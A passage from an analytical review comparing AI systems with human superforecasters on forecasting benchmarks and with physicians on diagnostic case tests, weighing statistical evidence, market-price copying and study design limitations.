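| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.2 percent lower |
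| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) | 0.3 percent lower |

The bots showed no clear improvement during the first four seasons. The professionals' lead in Q2 2025 was very unlikely to be due to chance (Metaculus reported a p-value of 0.00001), but most of it had disappeared by the next comparison, in spring 2026.

The last two gaps are not statistically significant because the score varies much more from question to question than the average differs from zero. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average was near zero (one-sided p = 0.247). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the results are compatible with either team being several points better.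 The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer is also well within chance (p = 0.784), so it isn't evidence of further progress.

Individual professionals still do well against bots. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually in spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In the summer, four did. Metaculus warns that luck affects these rankings more than it affects the team comparison, because having more forecasters makes it more likely that one of them is ranked in the wrong place.

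Combining bots helped only up to a point. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The earlier formula for averaging experts assumed they were all equally accurate, but the bots added to form larger teams were weaker. Bots that use the same few models and news sources are also likely to share errors, which averaging can't remove.

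The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete individually on one leaderboard, gives weaker evidence in the same direction. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot from the company Preseen finished third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that bots are as good as human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

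### How a forecasting system works

The systems near the top of these rankings usually run one or more models inside a scaffold that makes them research the question and forecast it several times. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted that in May 2026, models without scaffolds were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus community's combined forecast but were still far from that of the professionals.

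In the version of Cassi's pipeline that Bastani and colleagues described in January 2026, a model first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For a question about whether a government will fall, these might cover the coalition's majority and the date of the next budget vote. The program runs the searches and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5) then make forecasts from the remaining material, and another model reads their reasoning and sets a final probability. If the question comes from a prediction market whose price differs greatly from this forecast, a model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

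xAI's entry was much simpler. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question, web search, search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. The two systems tied for second place behind the superforecasters. A strong model may therefore need little scaffolding, although the entries used different models and the tie doesn't show how much either scaffold contributed.

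Metaculus has better evidence on this, because it runs dozens of bots with the same short prompt and different models. The best of these simple bots finished second out of 96 in Q2 2025, 14th out of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, so more elaborate systems have overtaken them. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but can't make up for a weak model. Alexander puts the lead of specialised systems at about six months. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, the one that reasoned more scored higher. Which parts of a scaffold matter is less clear. Metaculus surveyed bot makers about 33 features, and none had a statistically significant relationship with the score after correcting for the number of tests.

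Murphy took a more direct approach, removing parts of his system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, to see what changed. The system works in a loop of up to ten steps. At each step, the model updates a written summary, called the belief state, containing its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It then chooses an action, such as searching the web, reading a page, fetching a data series or submitting its forecast. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record for the next step. The system makes five separate attempts at each question and combines their probabilities.

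The simplest way to combine several attempts at a forecast is to take the mean. Another is to convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), average those and convert back. For forecasts of 50 and 90 percent, the first method gives 70 percent and the second gives 75, because averaging log-odds gives more weight to confident forecasts. Combining more attempts improved accuracy, and averaging log-odds did slightly better than taking the mean. In early trials, having another model read all the attempts and decide on a forecast worked worse than taking the mean.

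Murphy tested the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025. He reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The full system, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 73.3. Cassi's entry scored 70.8 on the same questions, and a baseline that used market prices and base rates, with no language model, scored 69.9. Murphy's system was the only one he compared that did significantly better than this baseline, and most of its gain came from dataset questions. However, Cassi submitted its forecasts live, while Murphy ran his system later, with a newer model and some risk that later information leaked into the forecasts. His comparisons between versions of his own system are more reliable because the versions use the same model and similar search tools.

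The belief state improved the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, mostly on market questions. It made no clear difference with GPT-5.4 (−0.4). On market questions, it also made separate attempts by the Gemini models agree much more closely, but not those by GPT-5.4, so it may have helped partly by reducing noise. On a separate set of 100 questions, a version that was given only its latest summary and search result at each step scored 2.4 points higher than one that was given the whole record, although the difference could be due to chance.

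Murphy also tried replacing the model's own updates with a formula. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical such results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately if it were not. The formula turned the two ratings into a change in the log-odds:

change = α × ln((rating if it happens + 0.5) ÷ (rating if it does not + 0.5))

The factor α reduces the change in the forecast, because successive search results often repeat the same information. With ratings of 8 and 4 and an α of 0.35, a forecast of 50 percent would rise to about 56. On 80 questions with the same evidence, the best version of the formula scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own updates and 63.1 for the starting probabilities. The model's own updates therefore beat the formula, whereas the clinicians Meehl studied did worse than formulas given the same data. This comparison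 is looser than Meehl's because the formula used the model's impressions of a text instead of recorded facts.

In one of Murphy's examples, averaging five attempts diluted an inference that the model made in only one of them. The question was whether WorldAtlas, a geography website, would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the change. In that attempt, the forecast dropped to 5 percent because such renamings usually fail, then rose to 65 percent when the model found the order and saw that Google Maps had complied. The forecast stayed there for seven more steps. At the last step, the model concluded that the site used static map images, which somebody would have to redraw by hand, and submitted 28 percent. It missed this in the other four attempts, and the average forecast was 57 percent. The website did not make the change. The best attempt had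 a Brier score of 0.08, and the average forecast had a score of 0.32. This is a single example that Murphy chose, but in the best attempt the model drew an inference from facts it had already found, which is closer to judgment than to retrieval.

De Neufville now thinks judgment of this kind matters less in forecasting than he used to think. He argues that people often rely on it because the full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. If de Neufville is right, a system with somewhat worse judgment than a superforecaster could still forecast as well by finding more information about the question. Research does not seem to be the whole explanation, though, because in Murphy's experiment, changing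 only how the system weighed the same evidence made a difference of almost five points.

### Objections to the parity results

Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' forecasts to clients, has been the most persistent critic of ForecastBench's conclusion. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, objects that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with a single snapshot of human performance from 2024. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The institute agrees that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, which is one reason for the new round. Good Judgment replies that another round of the same design would only provide a newer snapshot.

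The design has also favored people in one way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that the comparison was between a single model and the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. ForecastBench's human standard is therefore probably more accurate than a typical superforecaster working alone, but less accurate than a team that can discuss and revise its forecasts. The top AI entries now combine several forecasts too, so people have mostly lost this advantage.

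Much of the complaint doesn't apply to FutureEval, since its professionals are current and can discuss each question. In July Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus's professionals, who had led the models "by a large margin", as an example of a fresh human benchmark. The professionals did lead by a large margin in three of the first four seasons, but not in the spring and summer.

Even ForecastBench's published scores can mislead when compared across months. In March 2026 the institute adopted the Brier Index, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted that superforecasters then led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Comparing those figures with July's would not reliably show how fast the models improved. *The copier line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months while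 their underlying score stayed the same, because the scale's reference point had moved.

The number of entries is a separate problem. *The copier line* counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. If all of them were exactly as good as superforecasters, about 26 would still appear significantly better at the usual 5 percent threshold. The top entry has probably been lucky as well as skilled, so first place overstates how good it is. Luck is less likely to explain why systems from several companies reached the superforecasters' level in the same few months, though they answered overlapping questions and one favourable run of events could have helped them all. The institute acknowledges that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. FutureEval has less of this problem because Metaculus picks the bot team using a separate set of questions.

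Neither tournament yet provides much evidence about forecasting distant events. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026, and Good Judgment objects that such short-term questions limit the conclusions. It would prefer a competition over different time horizons, with continual updating and topics chosen by decision-makers. ForecastBench includes long-range forecasts, with up to eight resolution dates for each dataset question, from a week to ten years ahead. But the leaderboard can use only forecasts whose resolution dates have passed, and the ten-year forecasts from the 2024 round will not resolve until 2034.

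## Whether models add to the market price, and what tournaments leave out

ForecastBench takes its market questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, which already have a forecast for each question. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 36 cents implies a chance of about 36 percent. ForecastBench's main tournament gives entrants the existing forecast along with the question, so a model could score well by copying what other people think.

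### What copying the price would score

GPT-4.5, the top model in October 2025, came close to copying the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, as Bastani and colleagues reported, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. That was enough to lead all models on market questions, including several newer ones. A model with web access could do better by copying the current price, because the prices in the prompt are about ten days old when forecasts are due.

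*The copier line*, published under the name Dominus in August 2026, calculates what a forecaster would score by only copying the market price. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error, so a forecaster who always submitted that price would average zero. Adding back the market's average squared error (0.0769 in August) and converting the result to the Brier Index gives 72.3. The price in the prompt is older and its average squared error is about 0.0076 higher, so copying it would score 70.9.

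| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50 percent | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The second and third rows come from pairs of runs in which ForecastBench gave a model the same questions with and without the market price. Including the price improved 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.7 points. The models did barely better without it than if they had always answered 50 percent. When they had the price, their adjustments typically made the forecasts less accurate than the price itself. These were basic runs without search tools, and no such pairs exist for the systems that outside teams enter.

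Dominus also compared each of 527 entries with the market price, using a dataset of 423,396 resolved forecasts. It drew 2,000 random samples from each entry's questions, with repetition, to measure how much the entry's average depended on which questions it included. After a correction for the number of tests, which limited the expected share of false findings to 5 percent, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

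Only two entries came close to reliably beating the market price. Cassi's average squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's (p = 0.004 before correction), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017 before correction). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose as its standard in 2024, though their result rests on only 57 questions. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it ranked first on largely the same forecasts, so luck may still have helped it.

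The headline result also slightly overstates how poorly the entries did. *The copier line* describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but it tests scores measured against the more accurate price from the due date. An entry that exactly copied the price it was shown could fail this test if it had answered enough questions. Comparing entries directly with 70.9 is fairer, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than that.

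A close match with the price also doesn't prove that a model copied it. Half of the market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, where most sensible forecasters would give a similar number anyway. A system might also find the price through its own search, and outside teams don't publish their prompts. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison between them and Cassi is fair in this respect, because both could start from the price and try to improve on it.

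### Adding information without beating the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still know something it has missed. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this by moving an existing forecast, such as a market price, part of the way towards a model's:

combined forecast = price + λ × (model's forecast − price)

If the price is 70 percent, the model says 55 and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67. Let e be the price minus the outcome, and d the model's forecast minus the price. With the best choice of λ, the Brier score falls by

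(average of d × e)² ÷ (average of d²)

Even a model with poor forecasts can add to the market price if it tends to be below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low. Moving some way from the price towards the model's forecast will then improve accuracy.

Tiwari and colleagues gave 4,974 past questions to four freely available models, without search or the existing forecast. The best model's Brier score was 25 percent worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing ones by 3.35 percent. There was almost no gain on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The formula fitted to combine the forecasts gave the models a total weight of 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Showing the models the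 existing forecast roughly halved what they added. The gain was of similar size on 1,173 later questions, but it could have been due to chance. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) also found that combining a model with the market price improved predictions of which words executives would use on earnings calls.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) is more pessimistic. It compares a formula that predicts outcomes from the price alone with one that also uses a model's forecast. The gain is the increase in the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Because the formulas are fitted and tested on the same questions, even a useless forecast appears to add 1/(2N) on average for N questions, so the analysis subtracts that amount. Over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, the average gain was 0.0012, which means the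 probability assigned to the actual outcome rose by about 0.1 percent of its value. Newer models did no better than older ones. For 23 superforecasters in the 2024 round, the gain was 0.091, or about 9.5 percent.

Some of that contrast may come from timing. The analysis gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on the superforecasters' 56 questions, while *The copier line* gives 0.100 for the due-date price on almost the same set, probably because Vaticinus Research used the older price. Superforecasters who followed the news between that price and the due date, or checked the current price, would then appear to know something the market didn't, whereas most of the models couldn't search. Systems from outside teams, many of which can search, had an average advantage of 0.004, but it almost vanished when the analysis left out their best round.

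It may also be that no forecaster can add much to the market price. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. The models' weak results on busy markets fit that view. The superforecasters' lead over the market suggests that the price could still be improved on in 2024, although one round of 57 questions is too small to show by how much.

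### The Federal Reserve test

Many of the people making claims about AI forecasting sell forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, and FutureSearch and Preseen sell forecasts by AI systems. The Vaticinus analysis comes from researchers who also build forecasting systems.

Good Judgment objects to ForecastBench partly because of copying, which the July parity announcement did not mention. It also objects that some market questions require little judgment, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These look much like questions generated from a database. The objection is fair for those examples, but a database is less help with other market questions, such as those about casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan.

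Good Judgment points to a Financial Times backtest as better evidence. The test compared an AI system, financial markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls on what the AI system could have known. The system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanation for one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, superforecasters gave a cut a 100 percent chance, the market a little over 90 percent and the AI system at one point less than 90 percent.

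The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions. The differences on each decision are also small. If the market's probability in September was 92 percent and the AI system's was 88, their Brier scores were 0.006 and 0.014, compared with zero for the superforecasters. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study with a similar implication. If a market already picks the right outcome every time, another forecaster can beat it only by being more confident or by being right sooner. Superforecasters do seem to beat markets. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes a Financial Times comparison in which they were 30 percent more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025.

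Good Judgment goes further and argues that an AI system anchored to the market "structurally cannot" resist the market's overreactions. That applies to a system that relies on prices, but developers can withhold them. The models Tiwari and colleagues studied added about twice as much to the market forecast when they weren't shown prices.

### Trading profits

Trading profits could be strong evidence that a system adds something to the market price, because a trader profits from forecasts only by being right where the price is wrong. But the most striking reports of such profits are anecdotes. Astral Codex Ten describes meeting one founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who reported beating the stock market by 25 percent.

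At fair odds, a trader with no advantage has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. If the story is accurate, luck is an unlikely explanation unless a great many people tried. But an AI system could have an advantage without better judgment, because it can search hundreds of small markets for obvious mistakes that no person has had time to correct. The founder said there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and that his system had already taken it.

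Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, similarly warns in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that most AI systems that make money on Polymarket do so by quoting prices to both buyers and sellers, exploiting mismatches between prices, or reacting to news before others do. None of these requires a better forecast of the event. His own company does bet on its forecasts, and he says its profits fluctuate wildly.

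In a more systematic test, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days in early 2026, with web search and a notebook but little other help. Every model lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. On Polymarket, where the models could choose from the whole market and traded for about half as long, they lost 1.1 percent on average. Losses are an imperfect measure of judgment too, since a trader whose forecasts are exactly as good as the market's still pays fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Many people lose money as well. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis in which more than half of accounts lost money on the November 2026 elections. Founders who lose everything are also less likely to talk about it at a conference, so the successes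 reported there may not be typical.

### Conditional and causal questions

People who make decisions usually want to know what would happen if they acted. A conditional question asks for the probability of one event if another occurs, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Tournaments seldom include such questions because they can score the forecasts only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10 percent chance, about nine in ten forecasts will never be scored.

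Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they had not fully understood what a conditional question was. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess whether models were ahead of the average smart person. The institute is preparing a better test. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

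Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a reader who takes it as a prediction of cause and effect. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election, and the Democrats win 80 percent of the time if it is bad and 40 percent if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 70 percent of the time and a good one turns bad 20 percent of the time. The correct forecast is then a 53 percent chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win and a 33 percent chance after a Republican one, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

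Forecasting separately for each starting condition solves the problem in this example. The chance of a bad economy is 70 percent under either party with one starting condition and 20 percent under either party with the other, so the apparent effect disappears. Alexander points out that ten such yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a model. The method still depends on including every condition that matters, and we can't observe what would have happened under the other party.

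A computer game can show what would have happened if one thing had been different. In June 2026 the institute's researchers published a trial version of a forecasting test based on this idea in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which several societies build cities, develop technology and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. To ask a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the program play on.

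The two changes were switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. When told about the change, all nine models in the main comparison made forecasts that were closer to what happened in the altered game than their original forecasts. The new forecasts could still be poor. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 on the questions about the republic, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Its score was 0.165 when a meaningless condition was added, so the word "if" alone doesn't explain the worse score on the republic questions.

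One altered game can also differ from the original by chance. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each starting position many times and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs, but they have not yet done so. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, so success at forecasting the game may not carry over to forecasting people who adapt.

The game also lets researchers study shocks, which are too rare in real tournaments for them to learn much about calibration. When models forecast a civilization's treasury at least 180 turns ahead, the actual value fell below a model's stated 10th percentile about half the time, compared with one time in ten for a calibrated forecaster. ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions would not directly show this kind of overconfidence, because forecasters don't give a range when they answer them.

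### Consistency between forecasts

Related forecasts have to fit together. In the election example, the Democrats win 60 percent of the time overall, so somebody who accepts the two conditional forecasts must also give a bad economy a probability of

0.60 × 0.53 + 0.40 × 0.33 = 0.45

A model that answered 30 percent when asked directly would have made a mistake that the evaluator could see before the election. Consistency checks are therefore useful where outcomes arrive late or never. Lee and colleagues list such checks as future work for their benchmark. Passing them would not show that the forecasts were accurate, because probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

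Agreement between different forecasters is even weaker evidence. Astral Codex Ten asked how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system estimated 7 percent, Preseen's 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10 percent depending on the wording. All three may be right, but they may also have relied on the same published opinions, in which case their agreement shows only that the systems can reproduce the expert view.

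### Forecasts of AI progress

According to Alexander, the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one.

A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated underestimates are harder to dismiss, though a single unexpected acceleration could cause many of them at once. Some of the experts Alexander consulted do not think forecasting AI poses a special problem.

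If models learned their caution from human writing, they would share an error with people that averaging cannot remove. But the same errors could arise without imitation, because people and models both rely on how often similar things happened in the past, and that method fails when the pace of change increases. Comparing the sizes of their errors would not show which explanation is right, because people and models would be wrong together in either case.

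Specialist knowledge may help more here than general forecasting skill. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI experts have previously predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. Schwarz describes a leading human forecaster who expects to lose to FutureSearch's system on ordinary near-term questions. But because the system learned from past events, the forecaster expects to have a large advantage if AI transforms the world. Schwarz expects AI systems to become able to imagine such unusual events too, but he concedes that this ability is hard to test before the events occur.

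## Case tests of diagnosis and treatment against physicians

A patient usually has the disease before anyone tries to diagnose it, so researchers don't have to wait for an event as forecasters do. They can test diagnosis on past cases in which a biopsy, an autopsy or the later course of the illness revealed the answer. Doctors get this feedback less reliably in ordinary practice, because they may never learn whether the first diagnosis was right if the patient recovers or moves to another hospital.

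In a typical case test, a model and physicians read the same written description of a patient. They write either a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the case, or a plan for tests and treatment. Graders can check the list of diagnoses against the confirmed disease. A treatment plan rarely has a confirmed answer, so graders mark it against a checklist that experts wrote or rate its quality themselves.

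Expert ratings are the less reliable standard, and low agreement between raters limits how closely a model can match them. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second human panel rescored 30 hospital cases that an expert panel had scored. Agreement between the two panels ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, depending on what they were rating and which statistic the researchers used, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance agreement.

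### Teaching cases and emergency patients

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published clinicopathological conferences since 1923. In each, an expert reasons through a difficult real case in front of colleagues to reach a diagnosis, and researchers have long used these cases to test diagnostic programs. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of them to o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September 2024. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3 percent of cases and put it first in 52 percent. In 97.9 percent of cases, the list included a diagnosis that was correct, very close or potentially helpful. On 101 of the cases, the model did better than physicians had in an earlier study. It also chose the right next test in 87.5 percent of 136 cases.

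The journal had published all these cases with their answers, so the model might have remembered some. Its main training text ended in October 2023. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8 percent of the cases published before then and 73.5 percent of those published after, a difference that could easily be chance. But the percentages imply only 34 later cases, so the data are also compatible with a true drop of 20 points. The score on the later cases is more informative than the comparison because, if the cutoff date is right, the model listed the correct diagnosis for about 25 of 34 difficult cases that it could not have read.

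Three smaller experiments compared o1-preview with physicians' scores from earlier studies:

- On five cases about treatment and other next steps, with a marking scheme based on the views of 25 experts, the model's median score was 89 percent. Physicians using ordinary resources such as internet search had scored 34 percent, and those who also had GPT-4 had scored 41.
- On six diagnostic cases that their owners had never released, to keep them out of training data, the model scored 97 percent and physicians 74 percent. With so few cases, the gap was not quite statistically significant.
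- On 20 teaching cases divided into four stages, the model got full marks for writing up its reasoning 78 times out of 80. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, managed it 28 times out of 80, and residents, who are still training in a specialty, 16 times out of 72. But the model did not list significantly more of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss.

The graders in these experiments marked only the model's answers, so they knew a physician had not written them. Nobody treated a patient according to the model's plans, so the scores do not show whether patients would have done better.

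Style may also explain part of the largest lead in the write-ups. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) built Dr. CaBot, a system that writes discussions like those in the journal's conferences, using two similar past cases as examples. Five physicians read 62 discussions, half by CaBot and half by the original experts, and guessed who had written each. They were right 16 times, about half as often as chance would predict. They also rated the quality of CaBot's discussions higher. When a system can write more convincingly than experts in their own form, high ratings for its reasoning are weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

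Brodeur and colleagues' sixth experiment avoided several of these problems. They randomly selected 76 patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency room. At three stages, the finished version of o1 and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses, using only what the record contained at that point. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the article, reports that two other physicians determined the final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits. The same two physicians then graded the lists without knowing the source of each. The table gives the percentage of patients for whom a list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

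| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's assessment on arrival (triage) | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

At triage, o1's diagnoses were right for 51 patients, and the two physicians' were right for 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician was only two patients. In one case that The Public's Radio described, o1 correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the patient's illness.

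The model is unlikely to have read these hospital records before, because they were private. Judging by their guesses, the graders could rarely tell its lists from a physician's. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model can judge new cases on paper. It is weaker evidence about emergency doctors, because only two physicians took part and both were specialists in internal medicine. The graders gave a list the same score only 54 percent of the time before they discussed their disagreements. The records also contained other people's judgments, including a presumptive diagnosis at triage and, later, the emergency physician's own reasoning. Both the model and the physicians in the experiment could have copied some of these. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding how urgent a case is and where the patient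 should go. The preprint called the model's performance superhuman, but the published title omits the word.

### Models of 2026 in simulated consultations

OpenAI has since replaced both models with much stronger ones. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared four newer models and Doctorina, a scaffold for medical consultations, with eight physicians in Poland on 150 invented primary-care cases. Each participant questioned a simulated patient, then gave a diagnosis, a plan for tests and an initial treatment. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Doctorina.

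| | Correct first diagnosis (%) | Correct or a listed alternative (%) | Test plan (0–100) | Treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 57.0 | 85.0 | 66.9 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70.7 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7 | 91.3 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Doctorina | 82.0 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 83.7 |

In the second column, alternative diagnoses listed in the reference answer also count as correct, which raises physicians' scores the most. When physicians missed the reference diagnosis, they chose a listed alternative about two-thirds of the time. With alternatives counted, they did better than Gemini and GPT-5.6. Their larger deficit was in planning treatment, where reviewers rated 26 percent of their treatments poor or very poor, compared with 5 percent of Claude Opus 5's.

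The company's interest in the result is a reason for caution, especially about Doctorina's narrow lead over Kimi K3, which could be chance. Reviewers also graded the four standalone models in a separate batch from the physicians. Still, the competing models beat the physicians on first diagnosis by 10 to 22 points, and the company has little reason to inflate their scores.

All five AI systems missed the reference diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case missed it too. Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern, but so would badly written cases whose details pointed to another disease. Scores against an invented answer cannot distinguish between these explanations. The correlation between a correct diagnosis and the treatment score was below 0.3 for every group, including the human ones, so a test of diagnosis alone is weak evidence of how well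 a model or a doctor would manage the patient.

### Why one study found early diagnosis so weak

Two weeks before the *Science* article, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, an online medical reference. Each case unfolds in steps, with questions about possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. HealthDay (2026) reported failure rates above 80 percent for differential diagnosis and below 40 percent for final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the researchers work, said that the models fell short at clinical reasoning, but also that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of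 the time when it had all the relevant information.

The failure rates look so high largely because of how Rao and colleagues defined a failure. Each question required selecting every option that applied, and an answer that missed one or included one too many counted as a failure. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole question right only about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰), for a failure rate of about 80 percent. The models' actual average accuracy across all questions was between 81 and 90 percent.

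The strict rule probably penalizes differential diagnosis most, since several options are usually correct there. But it doesn't explain the whole gap, because in a regression on accuracy rather than failures, differential diagnosis still scored about 21 points below final diagnosis.

Rao and colleagues' main score has a similar effect. They plot a model's accuracy on each of the five types of question along the spokes of a wheel, join the points, and report the area inside as a share of the largest possible area. A model with 85 percent accuracy on every type scores 0.85², or 0.72. The best model's score of 0.78 and the worst model's 0.64 correspond to accuracies of about 88 and 80 percent. The score widens the gaps between models but ranks them almost exactly as plain accuracy does.

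Rao and colleagues concluded that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. But no clinicians took the test, which the researchers say was not designed for comparisons with people. It is also unclear from an incomplete answer whether a model considered too few diagnoses or only differed from the manual on one of them. The researchers left the models' optional reasoning settings off, so the results are a poor guide to how well the same models can perform.

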